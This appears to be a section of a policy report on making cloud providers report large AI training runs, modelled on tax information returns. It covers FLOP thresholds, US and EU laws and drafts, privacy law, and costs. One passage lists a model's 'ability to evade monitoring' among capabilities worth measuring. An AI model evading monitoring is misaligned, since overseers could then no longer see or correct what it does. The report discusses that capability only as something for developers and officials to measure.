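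### What a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would miss

Suppose providers could count every operation perfectly. The reports would still be useful only if large runs produced the models that governments worry about.

In December 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Anthropic's chief science officer (Kaplan, 2026), gave a reason to doubt this. It reported that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 FLOP in training (also reported in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). The figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after the first stage, according to a clarification from Anthropic noted in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong (backslashN, 2026). Since the claim covers only most of the models, some may have used more, and Vladimir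 Nesov, another forum member, thinks that Anthropic's largest models probably did.

Anthropic rents nearly all its chips, so provider reporting should work best for developers like it. But with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, Amazon and Google could have fully complied with the law without reporting the training of most of the year's Claude models.

A lower threshold would catch more of them. A few days before Kaplan's article, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a proposed safety threshold of 10^25 FLOP. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he said it was about 100 times below the leading models, which he put at roughly 10^27, and could burden smaller developers. On Kaplan's figures, many frontier models used less than 10 times the proposed threshold. Sacks is right that the threshold would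 reach much smaller companies, since a run of that size would take about 7 million chip-hours and cost roughly $14 million. But his objection is stronger against a law that requires developers to do expensive safety work. If the law only required the provider to file a report, it would cost a small developer little, just as the hospital's 1099 costs the carpenter almost nothing. A government could reasonably set a lower threshold for provider reports than for developers' own duties.

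Outsiders had trouble estimating these models' size. Nesov's comment in the same thread says that he had put some of the Claude Opus models at about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. After Anthropic's disclosure, he lowered his guess for the number of active parameters, the ones the model uses for any given token, from 650 billion to 450 billion. He also halved the amount of data per parameter to 60 tokens, which makes 27 trillion tokens in all. By the developer's formula, the revised run is

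6 × (450 × 10^9) × (27 × 10^12) ≈ 7 × 10^25 FLOP

This is about a quarter of his earlier figure, and it puts the run below the 10^26 threshold instead of above it. He now thinks that Anthropic used about half as many chips as he had assumed, and 16-bit numbers instead of 8-bit ones. A provider would know how many chips were used but could still be wrong about the number format. The format will matter more on Nvidia's newer Rubin chips, which by Nesov's account are 4.4 times as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones.

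Any fixed threshold also becomes less useful over time, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing. Nesov estimates that methods new in 2026 reduce the computing needed by about a factor of three, so a model that once required 3 × 10^26 FLOP could now take 10^26. If efficiency improved that much every year, a threshold of 10^26 would have to fall to about 3.3 × 10^25 after one year and 1.1 × 10^25 after two to catch models of the same ability. For this reason, Egan and Heim wanted the government to review the threshold regularly.

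Lawmakers often raise the dollar thresholds in tax law to keep up with inflation. Whether the threshold for AI training runs should rise or fall depends on the purpose of the report. If a government only wants to follow the most advanced developers, it could raise the threshold as their runs grow. If it fears a particular ability, such as help with making weapons, it would have to keep lowering the threshold, and would receive reports on more and smaller developers every year. backslashN worries that international agreements built on monitoring large computing clusters would gain less time than their supporters expected. Nesov replies that this depends on how much computing the dangerous abilities require, which nobody knows yet.

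Reinforcement learning weakens the link between size and ability further, at least if the count stops at pretraining. Kaplan's article compares models by their pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage, so lower is better. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, lists some of the figures alongside each model's score on an index of capabilities:

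| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 predicted text equally well after pretraining, but o1 scored far higher. GPT-4.5 predicted text best after pretraining but scored lower than both o1 and o3. Loss, or prediction error, isn't the same as FLOP, so the table doesn't show how well a complete count of operations would predict ability. But a provider that reported only pretraining might have treated GPT-4o and o1 as nearly the same model.

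The obvious remedy is to count every stage. This is easy for the developer and hard for the provider, because reinforcement learning may begin months after pretraining, on different chips, perhaps at a different company. A customer could also download a model that someone else had trained and improve it. The provider would then see only a modest amount of new computing, with no sign of the 10^26 FLOP that might already have gone into the model. (Developers might also divide a run among providers on purpose.)

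### Computing outside the training run

A single training run also uses only a small part of a frontier developer's computing capacity. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had the equivalent of 1.19 million H100s, which together could supply the 69 million chip-hours for a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 58 hours. No real run would use them all at once, since the chips are of several types and in different places, but such a run would take up less than 1 percent of Anthropic's capacity over a year.

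Epoch AI reports that most of Anthropic's computing expenses in 2025 went to research and training rather than serving users. Much research computing goes to experiments, in which developers test an idea on a small model before using it on a large one. These experiments produce many of the efficiency gains that make a fixed threshold out of date, and no single experiment has to be near 10^26 FLOP. A government that wanted early warning of rapid progress might learn more from the total amount of experimenting than from the final run.

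Running finished models matters for a different reason. A model can often solve harder problems with more computing power, and a company can run thousands of copies at once. Some of the dangers that concern governments, such as large-scale cyberattacks, would come from this use rather than from training. *Beyond Training* treats the cloud provider as the natural place to intervene in both training and running models. The checks would differ, however. For training, a provider can verify a developer once, when the developer opens an account, while for running models the paper envisages identity checks tied to individual requests.

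### Alternatives to counting FLOP

If FLOP is hard to measure and a doubtful guide to ability, the law could ask providers for something else. The main candidates differ in how much a provider can find out without the developer's help:

| Quantity | Can the provider observe it? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chips rented, and for how long | Yes | Doesn't reveal what the chips did |
| Money spent | Yes, on its own services | Prices vary between customers and over time |
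| FLOP in a training run | Only as an estimate | Depends on utilization, number format and identifying the run |
| Computing used for each purpose | Only roughly | The developer can mislabel its work |
| Pretraining loss | No | Misses reinforcement learning |
| Measured capabilities | No | Requires access to the model |

Spending is the measure closest to what a W-2 reports, since the provider already records it. But the amount of computing it buys depends on the price. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's effective price for an H100 in 2024 was between $1.50 and $2.50 an hour, so $100 million would have bought between 40 million and 67 million chip-hours. Epoch AI also estimated OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2024, and got the equivalent of 506,000 H100s based on OpenAI's spending but 384,000 based on electrical power. For the end of 2025, the two methods nearly agreed, at 1.64 million and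 1.74 million.

Lawmakers can reduce this problem by specifying the price used to calculate the cost. California's SB 1047, whose text appears in ETO AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, used a $10 million threshold for adapting an existing model and calculated the cost at the average market price of cloud computing, so a large discount from a provider could not have brought a developer below the threshold. But if everyone uses the same price, the dollar figure is effectively a count of chip-hours, and the law might as well use chip-hours directly.

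Other laws and proposals look at the company. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that US bills often use a high threshold for training, and California's SB 53 combines one with a revenue test. Legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. A proposed ballot initiative, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, also lists research spending above $500 million and more than 500 employees working on AI. These tests readily identify OpenAI or Google, which the government already knows about. But a cloud provider can't see a customer's revenue or staff numbers, and a secretive new developer might have little revenue and few staff.

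A government would learn much more about how a developer is spending its effort if computing were reported by purpose. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI developers disclose how they allocate their computing. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) describe how this could work. Each company would log every job's chip-hours, purpose, and details such as the model and type of chip, then publish the share of computing that went to each purpose. They think companies could cheat the basic version too easily, but that extra auditing could keep the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried hard to deceive.

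The provider could check the developer's total chip-hours. If a developer logged 100 million chip-hours and its providers had billed for 130 million, the government would know that 30 million were missing. But if the developer labelled 30 million chip-hours of research as customer service, much as the Ecuadorian firms raised their reported costs, the total would stay the same. Workload classification would catch some of this relabelling, though probably not if the work was mostly reinforcement learning.

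OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that developers set common limits based partly on pretraining loss. A cloud provider can't observe the loss, because calculating it requires the model and a set of test data. As oaoage explains, each company measures loss on its own code, so an official couldn't directly compare companies' figures. Kaplan objects, among other things, that developers could shift their effort to reinforcement learning, which the measure doesn't cover and which might be more dangerous. Developers would have the same incentive under any reporting rule that counted only pretraining.

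Tests of what a model can do come closest to measuring what governments want to know. According to oaoage, Anthropic favors a combination of measures, including a model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. A cloud provider can't measure any of these from the outside, but it can tell the government whose models might need testing. If nobody has heard of the developer, a name and the number of chips and hours used would be enough for an official to get in touch.

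## Duties that lawmakers have placed on cloud providers, and their legal limits

A cloud provider's billing department already knows a customer's name and how many chips the customer rented for how long. The argument's fifth premise is that the law can require the provider to report this information. In 2024 the US government proposed a rule that would have required some of this reporting for foreign customers, but it never put the rule into force. No US law appears to require cloud providers to report large training runs in general.

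### From identity checks to the 2024 proposed rule

The rule began as a measure against hackers, who had been renting American servers to attack American targets, then moving on before investigators could identify them. On January 19, 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, ordering the Commerce Department to make US cloud providers verify their foreign customers' identities.

In October 2023, Egan and Heim's *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* proposed building on that order with light identity checks for all customers and a thorough check for those approaching a computing threshold. The threshold would initially be near the amount of computing used to train GPT-4. A provider would get warnings when a customer reached, for example, 50 and 80 percent of the threshold, and would cut off anyone who reached it without passing the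 thorough check. It would report only customers that fitted a "high-risk" profile, such as a company with no clear source of funding.

A few days later, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI. It directed the Commerce Department to require US cloud providers to report when a foreign customer used their services to train a large model that might help with cyberattacks. The requirement covered fewer customers than Egan and Heim had proposed, because it exempted American developers. But it did not depend on whether the provider thought a customer looked risky.

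In January 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export controls, published a draft rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). A provider's report would have included the customer's name, address, source of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers and IP addresses, as well as an estimate of the number of operations in the training run and its expected start and completion dates. That would be enough to alert officials to a developer they didn't know about and give them a rough figure for the size of the run. But the rule did not require the developer to submit its own figure for comparison.

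The draft also did not set the threshold. Commerce would later publish technical conditions, possibly including an amount of computing, and update them as the technology changed. A provider had to report a run if it knew about it, and "knowledge" included being aware of a high probability that the run existed. The bureau could also infer knowledge if a provider deliberately avoided learning the facts.

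The penalties came from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president regulate dealings with foreigners during a declared emergency. The maximum civil penalty is a fixed sum of a few hundred thousand dollars or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For the run of 10^26 FLOP that cost $139 million in the earlier example, the provider could have owed $278 million. If a provider with a stake in the developer would gain $13.5 million by not reporting the run, then by the formula G/(G + F) it should report if it expects at least a 5 percent chance of getting caught. The act has a large drawback for a general reporting system because it covers only dealings in which a foreigner has an interest.

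For American developers, the government turned to a different law, the Defense Production Act. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), a second draft rule published that September, would have required US developers to report their own runs above 10^26 FLOP every quarter, and owners of very large computing clusters to report those clusters. Because cloud providers would have reported only foreign developers' runs while American developers reported their own, the government would not have received two reports on the same run, and officials could not have done the matching that makes wage reporting work.

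President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, before either rule was final. This removed the legal basis for the reports on training runs, and in practice that duty will not take effect unless a president or Congress revives it. The identity checks still have a legal basis because Trump left his own 2021 order in place. The AGORA database of AI laws lists the cloud rule as proposed but not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, which relies on a copy from March 2025. Commerce does not appear to have issued a final version or formally withdrawn the draft since then.

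Congress wrote "information at the source" into tax law in 1917, and it has lasted through more than a century of changes of government. The AI reporting duty was only an instruction to an agency, lasted less than 15 months and never bound a provider. Egan and Heim recommended starting with an executive order, which was reasonable if speed mattered most. But a provider has little reason to build a reporting system for a duty that the next president can cancel on taking office.

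### California's vetoed duties on cluster operators

California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, would have placed statutory duties on anyone operating a large computing cluster, including cloud providers. Before a customer used enough computing to train a model covered by the bill, the operator would have had to find out who the customer was, how it was paying and what it wanted the computers for, and assess whether it meant to train such a model. The operator would also have had to record the customer's login times and IP addresses, keep its records for seven years, and be able to promptly shut down the computers the customer was using.

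These duties depended on how much computing the customer used and did not require proof that the customer was training a model. The operator could therefore have avoided much of the measurement problem by working from chip-hours, which it knows, instead of estimating the FLOP in a run.

The bill's definition of a cluster was less well chosen, because it was based on computing speed, while the danger the bill was aimed at depended on the total computation in a training run. It covered connected machines with a combined peak of at least 10^20 operations per second, which is about 100,000 H100s for 16-bit numbers or about 50,000 for 8-bit numbers. An operator with 40,000 H100s would have had none of these duties, though it could have completed a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 72 days.

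SB 1047 also would not have required routine reports, since the operator would have shown its records to the state's attorney general only on request. If a hospital kept payroll records but sent them to the IRS only on request, the IRS could use them to audit a nurse it knew about but would not learn of a worker it had never heard of. Similarly, California officials could have used an operator's records to investigate a known developer, but they would not have learned of an unknown one, and provider reporting is most valuable when the developer is unknown.

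An operator could be fined at most $50,000 for a first violation. That fine alone would have deterred a provider that stood to gain $13.5 million by breaking the rules only if the provider expected a more than 99 percent chance of being caught. Later violations could cost $100,000 each, up to $10 million for a related series.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. His main objection was that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, and he said little about the cluster operators. The veto is therefore weak evidence that duties on cloud providers were unacceptable. But SB 53, a narrower law that California passed a year later, left those duties out.

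### Laws that ask the developer

California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The largest developers must also publish their safety frameworks and send the office summaries of how they assess the risks of using their models internally. New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) also places its duties on developers.

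The European Union's AI Act comes closer to reporting a training run. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount, or of learning that it will reach it. The act's preamble explains that developers can know this in advance because they have to set aside the computing before training begins. For a developer that rents, this means that its cloud provider has set the computing aside too, but the act does not ask the provider for a report. (The act calls the developer the "provider" of the model, which makes it easy to misread.)

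The Cloud Security Act, a US bill from June 2026, would let cloud providers voluntarily tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse by customers associated with US adversaries, according to the Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026). The Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Gottheimer Lead Bipartisan Legislation To Close Loophole* (2026) also describes the bill as giving providers the tools to flag suspicious behavior. Both announcements quote John Moolenaar, the bill's other sponsor, and in Gottheimer's he adds that the bill will "require" providers to verify their users' identity, which fits poorly with the voluntary scheme.

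Gottheimer had earlier prepared a mandatory version, a draft bill from January. The U.S. House of Representatives' *To require know your customer rules for United States cloud computing companies* (2026) would have required providers to verify foreign customers and notify the intelligence agencies and the government's cybersecurity agency about certain ones. Its title refers to training AI models, but the duty to notify would have applied to any use of the provider's services. The bill contained no penalty of its own. Other recent measures mostly control foreign access to chips and do not require general reporting of training runs. They include the export rule announced in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) and the Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed by 369 to 22, according to *House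 Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

| Law or proposal | Who reports | Trigger | Who receives the report | Is there a second report to match? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form W-2 | Employer | Paying wages | Social Security Administration, which shares it with the IRS | Yes, the worker's tax return | Usually a few hundred dollars per form |
| 2024 proposed cloud rule | Cloud provider | Knowing that a foreign customer is training a model that meets Commerce's conditions | Commerce Department | No | Twice the value of the transaction, or criminal penalties |
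| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Cluster operator, on request | A customer using enough computing to train a covered model | California attorney general | Partly, the developer's statement of compliance | $50,000 for a first violation |
| Cloud Security Act (bill) | Cloud provider, if it chooses | Suspected misuse by a customer linked to an adversary | Commerce Department | No | None, since reporting is voluntary |
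| EU AI Act | Developer | A model reaching 10^25 FLOP, or being certain to | European Commission | No | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| SB 53 | Developer | A serious safety incident | California Office of Emergency Services | No | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | Developer | A safety incident | New York Department of Financial Services | No | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

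Only the W-2 has both a third party's report and a matching report from the person it concerns. The European Union could get closest to this with the least new law, because it already collects notifications from AI developers. If cloud providers also had to tell the Commission about every customer that used enough chip-hours to pass 10^25 FLOP, officials could look for customers that had sent no notification.

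Voluntary reports are a poor substitute for mandatory ones. An employer has to file an employee's W-2 whether or not it suspects her of anything, so she has no reason to take offense. Under the Cloud Security Act, reporting would be voluntary, and a provider that reported a customer would be accusing it of misuse. The bill would remove a real legal obstacle and might lead to some useful tips, especially about small customers, but a provider with one dominant customer is unlikely to volunteer suspicions about it.

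### The Stored Communications Act

According to Gottheimer's announcement, the law generally prohibits companies from disclosing customers' content or records to the government. The main source of this prohibition is the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which covers companies that offer storage or processing to the public, as most cloud providers do. A provider that rents an entire data center to one developer under a private contract might argue that it is not serving the public, but relying on that argument would be risky.

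The act protects content, such as a customer's files, more strongly than records about the customer. Investigators generally need only a subpoena, which does not require a judge's approval, to get a customer's name, address, connection times, IP addresses and source of payment. The 2024 proposed rule would have required providers to report nearly the same facts about the customer, plus a few about the training run. But providers would have had to send in customers' names without a request, whereas investigators use a subpoena to get records about a particular customer.

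Congress could solve this problem with a sentence or two in a law on training runs, creating an exception like the one it has already written for reports of child sexual abuse material. A state can't do the same, because it has no power to create exceptions to a federal statute. If SB 1047 had become law, a cloud provider might therefore have refused to show the attorney general its customer records without a subpoena.

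Customer consent offers another way around the prohibition. The act lets a provider disclose records if the customer agrees, so a law could require providers to rent very large amounts of computing only to customers who accept reporting in the contract. The hospital similarly asks the carpenter for a Form W-9 before paying him. Lu explains that courts disagree about whether accepting an online company's terms of service counts as consent to searches, partly because so few people read the terms. This doubt is much weaker when a company's lawyers negotiate a $139 million contract.

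### Usage records and encrypted content

Even if Congress changed the Stored Communications Act, a reporting law would have to satisfy the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches by the government. The amendment does not normally apply to searches by private companies. But courts sometimes treat a company as the government's agent, because otherwise the government could avoid the warrant requirement by ordering companies to search their customers' files.

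According to Lu, the closest cases involve the reporting of child abuse images. Federal law requires online companies to report such images when they find them, but not to search for them. In 2020 a federal appeals court held that Google was not acting as the government's agent when it scanned a man's files, because it had chosen to do so. Lu thinks the 2024 proposed rule would have passed the same test, since it required providers to report the training runs they knew about but did not require them to search for any.

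This reasoning is harder to apply when a law depends on workload classification. Suppose Congress required every large provider to run a program that detects training from chip readings. A provider could no longer claim to be running the program for its own reasons. Customers could argue that the provider was searching on the government's behalf, and a court would have to decide whether they had a reasonable expectation of privacy in the readings.

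The Fourth Amendment probably does not protect a cloud customer's ordinary usage records. Under the third-party doctrine, people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to someone else. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court held that a phone customer had no such protection for the numbers he dialed, because the phone company recorded them for its own business purposes. Lower courts have said the same of IP addresses and the "to" and "from" lines of emails. Lu expects those courts to treat records of how much computing a customer bought and used the same way.

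Encrypted content differs from information that a customer shares openly with its provider. Amazon, Microsoft and Google let customers hold their own encryption keys and offer confidential computing, so a developer that uses these services has not shown the provider its training data or its model in any ordinary sense. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court also declined to extend the third-party doctrine to records of a phone's location over time, even though a phone company held them, because the records revealed so much and people could hardly avoid creating them.

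The legal scholar Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encryption cannot create a right to privacy, because the Fourth Amendment does not protect a message merely for being hard to understand. He compared an encrypted message to a letter in a foreign language. Lu sides with Kerr's critics, who reply that encryption is more like a lock, since nobody can guess a good key the way anyone can learn a language. The critics' analogy fits cloud computing better, because the developer uses encryption specifically to keep the provider out. But no court appears to have settled whether encryption creates a right to privacy for data in the cloud.

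The readings used in workload classification fall somewhere between billing records and the contents of a customer's files. They look like business records because a provider records power and temperature to keep its machines running, but the program uses them to work out what is happening inside a customer's computers. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court held that police conducted a search when they pointed a heat sensor at a house to find out whether the owner was growing marijuana under lamps. A federal appeals court later ruled that a city's collection of household electricity readings every 15 minutes was also a search, although a reasonable one. Both cases concerned homes, which get the strongest protection, and a commercial data center would get less. A law that required providers to report only chip-hours would avoid the issue.

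Detecting a run would not entitle officials to inspect it. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether police may open a file without a warrant when a company's software, but no employee, has identified it as illegal. A regulator should therefore expect to need a warrant, a court order or the developer's agreement before inspecting a model that a provider's software had flagged.

A broader objection is that a reporting law would start with an activity and identify whoever did it, rather than start with a suspect as an ordinary investigation does. Stanford CIS's *The SCA Requires a Warrant for AI Users’ Prompts and Models’ Responses* (2026) describes the debate over such "reverse searches", in which police ask a company to identify everyone who searched for a certain phrase or was near a crime. The law professor Paul Ohm argues that the Stored Communications Act probably does not authorise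 them and that they likely violate the Fourth Amendment. When the article appeared in March, the Supreme Court was about to hear *Chatrie*, a case on the constitutional question.

Ohm's worry has less force for training runs, because a count of rented chips is much less revealing than a search phrase, which can disclose an illness or a political opinion. Tax and banking law also depend on reports about people whom nobody suspects, such as a hospital's reports of every nurse's wages and banks' reports of every cash transaction above $10,000. In 1974 the Supreme Court rejected the banks' own Fourth Amendment challenge to the cash reports, though it did not decide what rights depositors had. Those reports are probably the best precedent for a law on training runs, as long as providers report only a few facts about large transactions.

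### Compelled speech

A cloud provider could object that a reporting law violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak. Courts usually let the government require businesses to disclose information that is purely factual, uncontroversial and not too burdensome to provide. Lu expects a customer's name, the date of a training run and the amount of computing used to pass this test easily.

The result is less certain if a provider has to judge whether a customer's model could be used for harm. The 2024 proposed rule applied to models that could assist cyberattacks, disinformation and other malicious activity. Lu criticises it for not explaining who would decide which models qualified, and thinks courts might examine such judgments more strictly than plain facts.

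Lu's objection may not fully apply to the draft, because the Bureau of Industry and Security planned to publish binding technical conditions. If these had specified only a number of operations, the provider would have had little to judge beyond the measurement itself. The objection is still a good reason to leave words like "malicious" and "high-risk" out of a reporting duty. Egan and Heim's high-risk profiles, for example, would be safer as a list of facts, such as whether the customer appeared on a government sanctions list.

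The law would be most vulnerable to legal challenge if it required providers to break their own encryption. In 2016 the FBI obtained a court order for Apple to write software that would help unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple argued that computer code is speech and that the government could not make it write code it objected to. The FBI got into the phone another way, so the courts never ruled on that argument. Lu thinks cloud providers would have a strong case, because a government backdoor would contradict their public promises about privacy and affect all their customers, almost none of whom would be training dangerous models. Other scholars reply that encryption software performs a function rather than expressing ideas, so the First Amendment should not cover it.

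A government can probably require a cloud provider to report a customer's name, the chips used and the hours of use, but it would struggle to obtain the training data or the model through the provider. Lu acknowledges that the easiest facts to collect may be the least useful to a regulator for judging danger.

### Cost and confidentiality

Companies objected to the 2024 rule mostly because of its breadth. i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, complained that the definition of a cloud service was vague enough to include ordinary file storage and blogging platforms, and that the identity checks went far beyond what the executive order required. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, supported the goal of keeping foreign hackers off American servers in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), but thought the proposed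 measures would not work.

Commerce estimated that the rule would cost companies between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. It did not know how many companies the rule would cover, so it based the lower figure on 25 providers and the higher one on those providers plus 1,812 telecommunications resellers, most of which the rule probably would not have affected. Most of the higher figure comes from checking foreign customers' identities and keeping the procedures for those checks up to date. Commerce estimated that reporting a training run would take a provider about 20 minutes on average.

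These complaints are therefore much stronger against universal identity checks than against reports on training runs. Universal checks can become expensive, as they have in banking. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on fighting financial crime in 2022. A law could avoid most of this expense by covering only customers that rent at least 14 million chip-hours, the minimum for a run of 10^26 FLOP in the earlier example. At $2 per chip-hour, such a customer would be spending at least $28 million, and the provider would already know it well.

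Providers would also file far fewer reports than the billions of information returns that the IRS processes by computer each year. All the AI chips in the world at the end of 2025 could supply about 175 billion chip-hours in a year. If customers rented all of those hours in blocks of exactly 14 million, providers would file about 12,500 reports. The real number would be far smaller, and an agency could have a person read each report.

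Commerce estimated that the government would also spend $409,200 reviewing 500 notifications under the 2024 rule. But it assumed that two officials would each spend 10 hours on every notification at $102.30 an hour, which comes to about $1 million. Either amount is small, but 20 hours would cover little of the work needed if a developer disputed what its chips had been doing.

Compliance with a reporting law depends more on enforcement than on the cost of paperwork. When American banks were first required to report large cash transactions, regulators barely enforced the rule for 13 years and few banks complied. In 1985 the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty, and Egan and Heim report that filings from other banks then rose sharply. A reporting law for cloud providers could be equally ineffective until a regulator fines one of them.

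Each report is more sensitive because there are so few of them. A stranger who saw the nurse's W-2 would learn her salary, but a rival or foreign intelligence service that saw a provider's report could learn when a developer had started its largest run and how many chips it was using, perhaps months before the model came out. Investors could trade on the same information.

Tax law has unusually strict confidentiality rules. Officials must keep returns and information returns secret unless a specific exception applies. An official who deliberately leaks one can go to prison for up to five years, and the taxpayer can sue for damages. These rules did not stop Charles Littlejohn, an IRS contractor, from giving journalists the tax information of Donald Trump and thousands of other wealthy Americans. He received a five-year sentence in 2024.

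Without a special rule, reports on training runs would have weaker protection than tax returns, because the general federal law against leaking trade secrets carries a maximum of one year in prison and allows any disclosure that another law authorises. Lawmakers could copy the tax rules and let only a few named officials see the reports. The January 2026 draft bill would instead send information about customers directly to the intelligence agencies, which would give foreign customers in particular a reason to avoid American providers.

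Statistics on large training runs would be harder to publish than the IRS's statistics on wages. The IRS can publish the total wages of American nurses without revealing what any one nurse earned. If only two developers had trained models above the threshold in a given quarter, either could subtract its own computing use from the published total and learn how much the other had used.

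## Small actors and activity below the threshold

A reporting law has to leave out small transactions, or the paperwork would cost more than the information is worth. The argument's sixth premise is that the developers who escape a cloud provider's report are few, harmless or detectable by other means. Many people escape tax reporting, but each costs the government little.

### How Congress moved the tax thresholds

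When Congress introduced "information at the source" in 1917, payers had to report payments of $800 or more. The threshold later fell to $600 and stayed there from 1954 until 2025, according to the IRS's *Increase in Threshold for Requiring Information Reporting with Respect to Certain Payees* (2026). Payment apps and online marketplaces, which file Form 1099-K, have a separate threshold that Congress has changed twice in recent years:

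| Form | Before 2021 | Under the 2021 law | Under the 2025 law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1099-NEC, from a business that pays a contractor | $600 or more | $600 or more | $2,000 or more for 2026, then adjusted for inflation |
| 1099-K, from a payment app or online marketplace | Over $20,000 and over 200 transactions | Over $600 | Over $20,000 and over 200 transactions |

The $600 threshold for apps never fully took effect. According to U.S. *House Report 118-857*, the IRS postponed it for 2022 and again for 2023, then planned an intermediate threshold of $5,000. In July 2025 Congress restored the old threshold retroactively.

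The House Ways and Means Committee's *The One Big Beautiful Bill Eliminates Democrats Onerous IRS Reporting Requirement* (2025) defends the higher thresholds as paperwork relief for small businesses and workers. The Tax Policy Center's *Backsliding on Information Returns Undermines Our Tax System* replies that computers have made reporting cheaper, so there is no reason to raise thresholds as prices rise. This argument is convincing for businesses that pay contractors but weaker for apps, where a low threshold produces forms about people who sold an old sofa for less than they paid and owe no tax.

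Inflation lowers the real value of a fixed dollar threshold without any vote in Congress. In 1954, $600 bought about what $7,000 buys today, so the reporting requirement gradually came to cover much smaller jobs. By contrast, as training becomes more efficient, increasingly capable models fall below a fixed FLOP threshold, so the law weakens unless the legislature updates it.

Gig workers reported less profit after several platforms cut back their tax forms in 2017. The platforms had been sending 1099-Ks to workers with modest earnings, then began to follow the $20,000 threshold. Massachusetts required forms for earnings of $600 or more, so the economists Andrew Garin, Emilie Jackson, Dmitri Koustas and Alicia Miller could compare workers on either side of its border (Nordqvist 2026, *Gig workers reported less profit when 1099 forms disappeared, study finds*). For every dollar that disappeared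 from the forms, workers reported about 17 cents less profit. The economists estimate that 770,000 workers across the country lost their forms and left out $560 million of profit, or about $730 each.

The other 83 cents were not necessarily hidden, since drivers can deduct fuel and other costs. The study also found that receiving a form did not make people significantly more likely to file a return, so provider reports might not prompt unknown developers to come forward. A regulator would then have to contact them itself, which is practical with a few hundred reports but much harder with millions.

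The government can afford these losses. Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation estimated that restoring the 1099-K threshold would cost $8.863 billion over ten years. The National Taxpayers Union argues in *Victory for taxpayers congress finally fixes the 1099-K mess* that this figure is too high because it assumes the IRS would have fully enforced the $600 rule. Even the full estimate comes to about $0.9 billion a year, just over 0.1 percent of the tax gap.

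### Workers whom employers call contractors

Some workers lose the protection of the W-2 because their employer misclassifies them. If the hospital wrongly treats the nurse as a contractor, it files a 1099 for the $60,000 and withholds nothing. The IRS still learns what she earned, but she has to find the money for the tax herself, and she can claim business expenses that no third party reports. TaxProf Blog's *Tax noncompliance and the gig economy* (2026) calls it common knowledge that contractors report less accurately and completely than employees do.

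The hospital saves its own $4,590 share of Social Security and Medicare taxes. If the IRS catches it and accepts that the mistake was unintentional, the hospital owes that amount plus $1,818. By the formula G/(G + F), misclassification therefore pays unless the chance of detection is above

$4,590 ÷ ($4,590 + $1,818) = 72%

This leaves out health insurance and other benefits, which would make misclassification more tempting, and the higher penalties for doing it on purpose.

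A similar problem could arise in computing if a developer leased a whole data center under a contract that named the developer as its operator. If the reporting duty fell on operators, the developer would report on itself, even though it rented every chip. Under tax law, a worker's status depends on who controls the work, whatever the contract calls the worker. A law on training runs could also disregard the contract's label and require the owner of the chips to report whoever uses them.

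### Small developers and cheaper training

For now, cost keeps small developers out of the largest runs. The 10^26 FLOP run in the earlier example costs $139 million, and few organisations can spend that unnoticed. In this respect, premise 6 is stronger for computing than for tax, where anyone can take a cash job.

Falling costs weaken it. If methods improved threefold every year, the rate Nesov estimates for 2026, an equally good model would cost $46 million after one year, $15 million after two and $5 million after three, even if chips got no cheaper. The last run would use about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, far below a 10^26 threshold, and thousands of companies could pay for it.

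A small group may not need to train a model, because anyone can download an open-weight one. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the best open-weight models were six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities.

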